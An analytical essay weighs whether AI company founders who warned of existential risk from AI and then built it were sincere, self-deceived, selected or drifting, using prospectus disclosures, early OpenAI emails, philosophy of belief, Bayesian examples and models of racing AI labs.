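# Founders who warned of existential risk and then built the technology: judging sincerity, motivated reasoning and institutional drift

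## The question, and the founders it concerns

Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI build some of the most capable artificial intelligence in the world. Each has at least one founder who has said publicly that the technology could destroy humanity, and some of these founders said so before they started a company. Regulators, donors, journalists and people with job offers from these companies all have to decide how to judge a founder who gives this warning and then builds the technology.

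Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, for example, it told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning appeared in its prospectus, which US companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before such a sale (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026), so it received nearly all of the $81 billion raised. It had already committed to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, so the buyers were helping to pay for more of the technology it had warned them about. Anthropic presented the sale as a step towards reducing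 the danger (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). On the first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the pull between safety and progress as one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company" (AP, 2026).

### The organisations and what they are building

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers and engineers founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. Altman had written earlier that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Seven former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, started Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that put safety more clearly first. Musk had warned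 about AI for most of a decade before he started xAI in 2023, which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX.

The warnings concern existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived. The meaning of a founder's estimate therefore depends on which outcomes it covers. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), and an estimate that covered every kind of existential catastrophe could be higher.

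The stated goal of most of these companies is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. There is no agreed definition, and *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares several. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Google defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Three years before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg proposed with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter a measure of intelligence that makes no reference to humans, based on how well an agent achieves its goals across a wide range of environments.

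These differences can matter a lot in practice because companies attach promises to the term "AGI". Leaked documents showed that Microsoft and OpenAI once tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan point out that such a contractual threshold may give a company an incentive to delay declaring AGI, or to stay vague about what its systems can do. It is hard to hold a founder to a promise to behave differently "once we reach AGI" until the founder has said what would count as AGI.

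### Four meanings of "compatible"

People who ask whether warning of a technology's existential risk is compatible with building it may be asking any of four questions, and much of the argument comes from mistaking one for another.

Founders can believe that a technology threatens human existence and still build it without contradiction, provided they don't think the danger would be smaller if they stayed out. This holds however large they think the danger is. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The range given by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts at 10%. He and a worried employee can therefore roughly agree on how dangerous AI is without settling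 whether Anthropic should build it.

Is it morally permissible to build? A founder could make the comparison correctly and still wrong other people, since those who would die in a catastrophe have not agreed to the gamble and most own no shares in the company. The departing researcher's phrase is naturally read as this kind of objection, which someone can make without disputing the odds.

Can founders keep believing that a technology is dangerous when they have incentives to build it? Success brings wealth, status and investors who expect a return, and each of these makes it more comfortable to think that the danger is under control. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, pointed out two statements in the filing that are in tension. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best models, and also that capabilities may "advance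 more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The company's leaders will repeatedly have to decide how large a gap between capabilities and safety measures they can tolerate, with money at stake each time.

Can the organisation keep its purpose as it grows, even if the founders never change their minds? Most of the people who end up running a large company did not found it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board, and the seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters.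 Such arrangements make sense only if the founders thought that good intentions might not be enough, although the founders also benefit from their voting block, which keeps them in charge.

Showing that Anthropic's strategy is coherent does not answer the objection that nobody consented to it. Similarly, evidence that a company has abandoned its early promises does not show that its founders were confused or lying when they made them.

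### Five explanations

Suppose, then, that a founder has warned of existential risk and gone on to build. The most charitable explanation is that the founder has a sincere and consistent strategy. On this view somebody will build the technology regardless, so it is better for careful people to be among the leaders, where they can study the most powerful systems and influence how others behave. Amodei gave a version of this on the day of the share sale. Amodei compared recent progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles per hour and can now go at 200, and said that Anthropic would drive at perhaps 90 and put the rest into building its models properly. (Ninety is still half as fast again as before, which may be why the comparison has not satisfied everyone.)

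Selection can produce the same pattern even if the worried, as a group, would not endorse the founders' strategy. Imagine 1,000 people who all fear advanced AI but disagree about whether one more careful company would help. Suppose 950 think it would make things worse and go into research, policy or other work, while the other 50 start companies. Nobody has reasoned dishonestly or changed their mind, yet everyone running an AI company comes from the 5% who were most optimistic about what another careful company could do. The same sorting can continue inside a company when employees who lose faith in the plan resign and those who still believe in it stay.

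Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. A founder who reasons this way is not lying. They might write the same things in a private diary as in a press release, so testing whether they are sincere will not reveal it.

Institutional drift occurs when an organisation's conduct gradually moves away from its stated purpose, even if no one intended it. A manager relaxes a safety rule to meet a deadline, a large customer asks for an exception, or a rival releases something first. Each decision looks defensible by itself, but after some years the company does things its founders would once have refused.

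Finally, the founder may be insincere. They may never have held the belief, or they may have given it up but kept professing it because it attracted staff, money or the attention of governments.

| Explanation | What one should find if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere, consistent strategy | The founders say in advance what would make them slow down or stop, and then do it at real cost | They reach the stopping point and rewrite it |
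| Selection of the optimists among the worried | The founders were more hopeful about building than equally worried peers before they had anything to gain | Peers who chose not to build were just as hopeful |
| Motivated reasoning | The founders' honest views soften after money and status arrive, and they examine bad news more harshly than good | Their views move against their interests as often as with them |
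| Institutional drift | The founders' views hold steady while the company loosens its rules in small steps | The loosening came from the top in a single deliberate decision |
| Insincerity | The founders contradict their public warnings in private, or vary them to suit the audience | They make costly sacrifices for safety out of public view |

### Telling the explanations apart

A piece of evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. For sincerity and insincerity, probability theory gives the rule exactly:

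P(sincere | evidence) / P(insincere | evidence) = [P(sincere) / P(insincere)] × [P(evidence | sincere) / P(evidence | insincere)]

The left side is the odds that the founder is sincere, given the evidence. The right side is the odds before considering the evidence, multiplied by a ratio that measures how strongly the evidence favours sincerity.

The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity by this standard, because a company that sells shares in the United States has to disclose serious risks whatever its founders privately think. Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere founder's company would print such a warning with a probability of 95% and an insincere founder's company with a probability of 90%. Someone who began at even odds should then end at about 51 to 49. Now suppose that a founder gives up a valuable contract for safety, and that 30% of sincere founders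 would do this in the same position but only 3% of insincere ones. Even odds become ten to one. What founders gave up is therefore usually worth more attention than how gravely they spoke. The absence of a sacrifice proves rather little, however, since most sincere founders in this example would also have kept the contract.

We can infer only a little from the length of the warning, since lawyers evidently have other reasons for writing long lists of risks. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, and Mills put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Mills also put the quantum computing company Quantinuum's section at 50,400 words, and few people expect quantum computers to end civilisation.

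Tone may be more informative, though it is harder to interpret. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and judged that it was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. A company that used existential risk to sell itself would presumably emphasise the danger. But a founder who alarms the public and reassures investors is changing the message to suit the audience, which is one sign of insincerity, although an honest founder with cautious lawyers would probably do the same.

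The idea that talk of extinction is just marketing has a broader problem. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang, then of Nvidia, all stood to gain enormously from AI, yet publicly dismissed or made light of the danger. If the warnings were simply good for business, it is strange that so many successful businessmen chose not to give them. This does not rule out marketing as a motive for any particular founder, because a young company that needs idealistic researchers may benefit from a message that would be useless to an established one.

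The size of an apparent sacrifice can be hard to measure. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic's legal duty to humanity could lead some investors to discount its stock. The duty would then be a cost that an insincere founder might avoid. The shares sold at $83, above the company's initial range of $70 to $78. Perhaps they would have sold for more without the duty, but there is no way to know.

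Several of the explanations can be true together. Selection might put unusually hopeful people in charge, their judgement might become a little more biased as the company grows rich, and the staff below them might loosen the rules for reasons of their own. Co-founders may differ, and the same person may be sincere in one decade and not in the next, so evidence for one explanation can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum, includes a summary of a critic's argument that Anthropic quietly weakened its own safety policy over time. The critic concludes that the company's real mission is commercial and strategic. If the weakening happened as described, it is at least as good a sign of drift as of a hidden purpose. Telling the two apart would require knowing who proposed each change and what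 the founders said about it at the time.

A flaw in how founders reached a decision does not show that the decision was wrong. A founder who wanted to build may have looked for reasons to do so and found good ones. Whether building raises or lowers the danger depends on rivals, governments and the state of safety research, and someone judging the founder has to look at those separately from the founder's motives.

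## Establishing what the founders believed

Outsiders cannot observe a founder's beliefs, but they can compare what the founder told the public with what they wrote to colleagues, paid for and planned. This is easier than usual for OpenAI's founders because Musk sued Altman, and the case made many of their early emails public.

### What it means to believe a warning

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argued that to believe something is to match closely enough a certain pattern of dispositions to act, feel and draw conclusions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so if asked, go to the fridge when they want one, feel surprised to find it empty and infer that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, so a founder who says with feeling that AI might kill everyone has shown only one part of the pattern.

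In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle that fits AI founders fairly well. People who believe that the ice is dangerously thin will warn other skaters, and they will also skate warily, shudder and imagine possible disasters. A founder who warns of existential risk and then builds the technology shows only some of these signs of belief.

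Founders may have a good excuse for acting against their stated beliefs. A stingy man might not mention his beer to a thirsty guest, and nobody would conclude that he had forgotten it was there. His excuse works because his odd behaviour ends when the guest leaves. The usual excuse for founders is that rivals would build the technology anyway. If that explains their conduct, they should be cautious wherever rivals aren't putting pressure on them, for example in the rules they write for their own company, the laws they support and what they tell job applicants.

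Some people will match about half of the pattern. Schwitzgebel imagines Kaipeng, a man convinced by the Stoics that death is not bad. Kaipeng can recite the arguments and accepts them each time, yet he trembles on the battlefield. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say that Kaipeng has the belief or that he lacks it, and that we should just describe how he thinks and acts. A founder could accept the arguments about extinction in the same divided way. *Against dispositionalism* defends a rival theory, on which a belief is a relation to a structured representation in the mind. That theory may leave more room for a founder to believe the warning fully and still act against it, but outsiders would have to judge from the same evidence.

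A founder who believes a warning may still be less than honest about it. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished two virtues, Accuracy and Sincerity. The New York Review of Books summarises Accuracy as taking care to get one's beliefs right, and Sincerity as expressing what one really believes. Self-deception is a failure of Accuracy and has to be checked for separately. Williams thought that Sincerity required more than not lying. He imagined a woman who tells you that someone has been opening your post, when she opened it herself. Her statement is true, but it misleads you because you assume she means somebody else. To judge whether founders were sincere, we therefore have to ask what their listeners would reasonably have taken them to mean.

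A founder's sincerity can also change over time. The sociologist Erving Goffman called performers sincere if they believe in the impression they give, and cynical if they neither believe in it nor ultimately care what the audience believes. He thought that people often move from one to the other. One couple who ran a tourist hotel in Shetland had to put on middle-class manners for their guests, and within a few years were becoming middle class themselves. People can also move from conviction to cynicism. A founder might start talking about extinction to impress donors and come to fear it, or start out afraid and later repeat warnings they no longer believe. Any judgment about what a founder believed should therefore specify when they believed it.

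### Ranking the evidence

Private statements usually deserve more weight than public ones, because people have less reason to perform when they think few others are watching. People also generally have less control over some of their behaviour than over their words. Goffman noticed that Shetland hostesses listened politely to a visitor's compliments about the food but watched how quickly he ate to check whether he liked it. He also saw that a visitor who knows about the check can eat eagerly on purpose. Founders can perform in private too, for example in an email to a possible backer.

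Statements founders made before they had much at stake deserve more weight than later ones. Once their shares, employees and reputation depend on a belief, they have reasons to profess it or tone it down whether or not they hold it.

Finally, costly acts deserve more weight than cheap ones, as with the founder who gave up a valuable contract. Suppose again that we start at even odds, and that a founder gives a speech about extinction. A sincere founder would give it with a probability of 0.9 and an insincere one with a probability of 0.6, since speeches are easy and attract attention. Now suppose instead that the founder gives up something valuable for safety, which a sincere founder would do with a probability of 0.5 and an insincere one with a probability of 0.1. Because the starting odds are even, the probability that the founder is sincere is simply:

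Cheap warning: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

Costly act: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83%

Further speeches add much less evidence than the first, because a founder who gave the first for show would probably give the others for the same reason. Ten independent speeches would each multiply the odds of sincerity by 1.5, giving about 58 to one, but the real figure is much closer to that for a single speech. If a founder had the chance to perform the costly act and declined, the probability of sincerity would fall from 50% to 36%.

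For a sacrifice to be evidence of sincerity, people must also have made it because they believed in the danger. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered their colleague Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 plus a small share in the start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm that Altman ran. Zaremba apparently gave up a lot of money. He might have done so because he feared what others would do with AI, because he liked his colleagues, or because he wanted to do exciting research.

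### The record up to 2016

| Evidence | Audience | Position at the time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's interview, 2011 | Readers of a community blog | Co-founder of a year-old company | Low |
| Musk's warnings, 2014 | The public | Investor in AI companies | Low |
| Musk's gift for safety research, by August 2015 | The public | Investor in AI companies | $10 million |
| Altman's blog post, February 2015 | The public | Head of Y Combinator, with no AI lab yet | Low |
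| Altman's emails, May and June 2015 | Musk | Proposing an AI lab | Low |
| Sutskever's email, January 2016 | Three fellow founders | Leading researcher at a three-week-old lab | Low |
| Amodei's safety paper, 2016 | AI researchers | Researcher, five years before Anthropic | Research time |

The early record is good on timing and fairly good on privacy, but it contains few sacrifices.

Shane Legg's interview is among the better evidence. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates it to 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind and before Google bought the company. In his standard letter to experts, reproduced in *Interview series on risks from AI*, the interviewer said he was not a journalist and was writing for a community blog. Legg therefore had little publicity to gain, although the blog's readers were already inclined to worry about AI and some might have made good recruits.

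Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He was asked what would happen if people built AI badly, so these figures aren't his overall probability of extinction. He also gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, so the danger he described could come within his readers' lifetimes.

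Legg was already explaining why someone with these fears might build AI. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should learn to make AI provably safe before trying to create it, Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because abstract analysis of safety would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of how such a system would work. This view is convenient for a man with an AI company, but he expressed it alongside an alarming estimate he had no need to give. He later raised the danger with people he wanted to hire. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told Time that her conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. Such warnings could drive away good candidates, though they could also appeal to people who want their work to matter.

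Musk warned much more loudly. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that it could be humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Kedmey reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014). CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes him more fully, and there he also leaned towards national and perhaps international regulation. He had already invested in AI companies, including Vicarious, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. Silicon UK reported that he told his interviewer the purpose was "keeping an eye on what's going on" and not commercial, though an investor who only wanted returns might well have said the same.

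Musk's gift is harder to dismiss. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) recorded that he had donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for researchers working on these risks. This was a very large sum for the recipients, since two of the main organisations in the field had budgets of about $1 million a year each. But it was a small sum for Musk, who was a billionaire many times over, and that weakens it as a costly signal of sincerity.

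Musk's private messages show real fear, though partly of a rival. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote to Brockman in February 2016, adding that a win for the company would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This still counts as fear of an existential risk if he thought DeepMind might gain permanent control over everyone else. But it is rather different from fear of the demon that no one can control, and it leads more easily to the conclusion that Musk should build AI himself.

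Altman's blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, contains more reasoning than Musk's remarks. Altman argued that a superhuman machine could kill people without hating them, much as we wash our hands without any ill will towards the bacteria. It might be pursuing some other goal and need the resources that humans use. He thought that an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He also wrote that surviving superhuman AI "may not be possible", and criticised people who accepted the danger but assumed it was far away. By Schwitzgebel's standard, these inferences are some evidence that Altman believed in the danger, since a person repeating a slogan would have less reason to work out what follows from it.

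Four months later Altman said in an interview that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, reported the remark along with Altman's suggestion that President Obama should commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research. The first comment sounds like a joke, but people joke about things that frighten them, so it is weak evidence either way of what he believed.

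By then Altman had privately proposed building the technology. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces his message to Musk of 25 May 2015, which became a court document in their lawsuit. Altman wrote that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

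The email is valuable evidence because Altman was privately giving Musk the same justification that AI founders now give in public. He did not talk about the danger only to outsiders. But he was also making a pitch. Musk was rich, had spent the previous year warning about AI and plainly distrusted Google, so a cynical Altman might have written much the same email.

The follow-up messages make the sincere reading somewhat more likely. On 24 June, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that five people should govern the technology. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the lab released anything that might compromise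 the safety of humanity. No rival was forcing him to add these rules, and we would expect a worried founder to propose them. But they were easy to propose, and Musk would have been glad to read them.

The June email also contains an awkward passage about a letter calling for regulation. Altman thought it best to wait until the lab was under way and then release the letter with a message like "now that we are doing this, I've been thinking a ..." what constraints the world needs. He expected more people to support it by then. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

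One can defend the delay, since a letter from the head of a serious AI lab might carry more weight than one from an investor, and Altman had told Musk in May that they would "aggressively support all regulation". But the delay also meant that he would start building before he asked for constraints. The proposed wording is harder to defend, because readers would have assumed that running the lab had led Altman to think about regulation, when he already had a letter in mind and had chosen to hold it back. The wording is very close to Williams's example of the woman and the post. It counts against Altman's candour more than against his belief in the danger, since someone can sincerely want regulation and still mislead people about when he started to want it.

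After OpenAI launched, a similar gap appeared between its private plans and its public message. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared the new lab's promise to spread AI widely to sending every household instructions for a nuclear weapon that would usually explode while being built if the builder made any mistake. Someone forwarded the essay to Musk, who sent it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, replied on 2 January 2016 and accepted that openness could help an unscrupulous person build an unsafe AI if there were a "hard takeoff", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results, he explained, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right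 strategy for recruitment for now.

Sutskever was evidently taking a catastrophic scenario seriously in an email to colleagues he had no obvious need to impress, which is better evidence of belief than a speech. The same email shows that OpenAI's founders saw openness partly as a way to attract staff, and expected to give some of it up. They didn't keep this entirely secret. In a draft answer to a fact-checker at *Wired* in March 2016, Brockman acknowledged that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Still, someone who joined because of OpenAI's name could reasonably have felt misled.

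In 2016 Dario Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on how machine learning systems might cause accidents, for example when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. He did this work before he had a safety-focused company to promote, which makes it better evidence than a speech that he took AI safety seriously. But someone could write the paper without expecting AI to threaten human survival, so it is much weaker evidence of how large he thought the danger was.

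The emails are a selection, and each side had reasons to choose messages that helped its case. Some came out through the lawsuit, and OpenAI published others in 2024 while it was in dispute with Musk. The emails are also mostly about OpenAI, and comparable private messages from DeepMind or Amodei might lead to a different conclusion.

### Whether the warnings were marketing

Many sceptics think AI companies talk about extinction because it sells AI. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ryan Calo, a law professor, responded in Undark that "Doomsaying is great marketing". He argued that if AI is powerful enough to end the world, businesses will fear being left behind without it, and governments will fear losing to China. He also argued that discussing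 a hypothetical catastrophe costs companies much less than dealing with the bias, errors and energy use of their existing products.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng described further incentives to warn of AI doom in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Investors may think that a technology capable of destroying the world must be worth a lot. Large companies can push for rules that burden their competitors, and a founder can pose as the saviour who will build safe AI. Ng also suggested that a person could become more alarmist without planning to, by making a mild warning, receiving attention and praise, making a stronger one, and then feeling obliged to be consistent.

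I find this last version the most plausible, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. Calo himself thinks most of the signatories are genuinely concerned, and Ng admits that it is hard to guess any particular person's motives. On this view, incentives help determine which warnings people repeat and amplify, whatever the speakers believe, so proof that a founder was sincere would not refute it.

The cruder version, in which founders took up the danger in order to sell AI, does not fit the early record well. If it were true, we would expect them to start warning when they had something to sell, and to emphasise the danger most when recruiting. But Altman published his blog post ten months before OpenAI launched. In December 2015, when he and Musk exchanged drafts of the opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Both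 drafts promised to benefit humanity and to spread AI widely, free from financial obligations. Neither mentioned extinction, even though this was the most important paragraph of an announcement meant to recruit people.

People without AI companies had also been giving the warning for years. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI might be more dangerous than any previous technology, including nuclear weapons, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long worked on the problem at a nonprofit, reply to the marketing charge in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They write that they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI existed that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before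 he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. (Authors do sell books and nonprofits do need donors, but neither benefits when a frightened reader buys more AI.)

This shows that the founders did not invent the danger to promote their companies, but not that any particular founder believed in it. An insincere founder would also have good reason to profess a fear that respected academics already held.

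It also leaves open whether later warnings were sincere. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Altman's 2015 post with his 2023 testimony to Congress. They say he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity in that testimony but didn't mention the threat to humanity's existence. Such an omission can mislead even if every concern listed is real. But Altman signed the extinction statement that same month, so he was hardly concealing his view, and a founder who warned of extinction to impress politicians would presumably have mentioned it to them. Altman seems more likely to have been adjusting his message to his audience, which founders do whether or not they are worried.

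Even strong evidence of what a founder believed in 2016 is weaker evidence of what they believe today. Suppose we were 83% confident that a founder was sincere in 2016. Suppose also that over the next decade, as the money grew, a sincere founder had a 30% chance of losing the belief and an insincere one had a 10% chance of acquiring it. Our confidence today should be 0.83 × 0.7 + 0.17 × 0.1, or about 60%, which is what a single warning that required little sacrifice would have given us. These probabilities are illustrative, but the example suggests that anyone who wants to know whether Amodei meant what he wrote in his 2026 essays should look mainly at what he was doing, and giving up, in 2026.

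## Calculating whether building can follow from the belief

A founder who sincerely believes that AI might kill everyone can still have a good reason to build it. The usual reason is that others will build it anyway, so it matters who builds it first. Altman made this counterfactual argument to Musk in 2015. It compares the danger in two possible futures, so we can work out what has to be true for it to succeed.

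### The net-risk test

Let u be the probability of catastrophe if the founder stays out and others build. If the founder builds, let s be the probability that the founder's system determines the outcome, perhaps because it is the first to become far more capable than people, and let c be the probability of catastrophe in that case. Otherwise somebody else's system determines the outcome, but the founder may have made that system more dangerous by speeding up the race. Let a be this added risk.

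The total risk if the founder builds is therefore:

s × c + (1 − s) × (u + a)

The total risk if the founder abstains is just u. Net risk is the first figure minus the second. It is negative, which means that building makes the world safer, only if:

s(u − c) > a(1 − s)

The left side is the chance that the founder's system decides the outcome, multiplied by how much safer it is than the alternative. The right side is the chance that someone else's system decides it, multiplied by the harm from the faster race.

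Suppose the risk is 20% if the founder stays out and 10% if the founder's system decides the outcome, and that the founder has a 25% chance of being in that position. The result then depends on how much the founder speeds up everyone else:

| Risk added elsewhere (a) | Total risk if the founder builds | Change from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 2.5 points lower |
| 2 points | 19% | 1 point lower |
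| 3.3 points | 20% | None |
| 5 points | 21.25% | 1.25 points higher |

A founder who has a one-in-four chance of building the decisive system, and would make it half as dangerous as a rival's, reduces the total risk by only an eighth, even if their work doesn't speed up the race at all.

The overall level of danger does not affect the result of the test, because doubling u, c and a together doubles both sides of the inequality. Anthropic's claim that its existence lowers total risk depends on how these quantities compare, so a founder cannot support it just by showing that AI is very dangerous.

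The formula only works if a single system decides the outcome. If any company's system could cause the catastrophe, a careful newcomer adds a danger without removing one. In the example with 2 points of added risk, humanity would have a 78% chance of surviving the other companies' systems and a 90% chance of surviving the founder's. If these dangers are independent, the total risk is about 30%, compared with the earlier figure of 19%. A founder who expects several companies to have extremely powerful systems at once needs a further argument, for example that the founder's own system would help protect people from the others.

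### Which inputs a founder might get wrong

The margin in the example is thin. If we keep the added risk at 2 points and change one other input at a time, building stops helping fairly soon:

| Input | Value in the example | Building stops helping at | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if others build alone (u) | 20% | 16% | Thinking rivals are more reckless than they are |
| Risk from the founder's system (c) | 10% | 14% | Overrating one's own care |
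| Chance of deciding the outcome (s) | 25% | 16.7% | Overrating one's own prospects |
| Risk added elsewhere (a) | 2 points | 3.3 points | Assuming rivals would have gone just as fast |

Smaller mistakes can add up to the same result. If the true values are 19%, 11%, 22% and 2.5 points, a founder would have been nearly right about each one, but building would slightly increase the risk.

The added risk is probably the hardest input to know, because nobody can observe what rivals would have done if the founder had stayed out. If a competitor releases a model early, its managers may have been reacting to the founder's company, to another company or to their own investors. The founder can test their own system for dangerous behaviour, although tests on today's systems may reveal little about much more capable ones. The easiest input for outsiders to check is the chance of deciding the outcome,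 since they can roughly compare a company's models and computing power with those of its rivals.

I expect founders to flatter themselves most about how careful they are, because they know their colleagues' good intentions from daily contact but mostly see their rivals' conduct from outside. If the heads of four companies each believe that their own system would be half as dangerous as the others', at least three of them must be wrong.

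Founders may also be mistaken about whom they are replacing. If they hire mainly from the most careful existing company, or take its customers, they may displace that company rather than an average one. Suppose that the overall risk without the founder is still 20%, but that the systems the founder would displace carry a risk of only 12%. The remaining systems must then average 22.7%. Adding 2 points to their risk brings the overall risk to 21%, so the founder has increased it even though the founder's system is safer than those it was likely to replace.

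The risk if others build alone should include the possibility that nobody builds. The 20% in the example combines a 25% chance of catastrophe if others go ahead with an 80% chance that they do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. This makes it likely that someone would have kept trying without any particular founder, but it is weaker evidence that someone would have succeeded as quickly.

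A founder might also hope that the added risk is negative, because rivals copy the founder's safety methods or accept laws that the founder supports. If building made everyone else's systems 2 points safer, total risk in the example would fall to 16%. The hope is reasonable but needs evidence that rivals changed their behaviour and kept to the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of how well these work in the long term is limited.

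### What an extra competitor does

Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate the effect of adding another competitor by modeling a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, which is partly luck, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

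Each team values success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Its "enmity" towards the others, e, measures how much it minds a rival succeeding. When e is 0, the team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

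Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, and that a team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing to a safe rival by e times the safety level, so the gain is ε × safety × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with a probability of 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The cost is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

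safety level = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. It rises to 67% with three teams and 80% with five. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is still 1, two teams take every precaution and the risk is zero, but a third team raises it to 33%.

This undermines a founder's plan to be more careful than rivals. We treated the danger of the founder's system as a fact about the founder in the net-risk test, but in the race model it depends on the competition, and the newcomer skimps on safety like everyone else. The founder could avoid this by minding less if a rival wins, but many founders enter the race because they mind a great deal. Musk's private messages about DeepMind, for example, suggest very high enmity.

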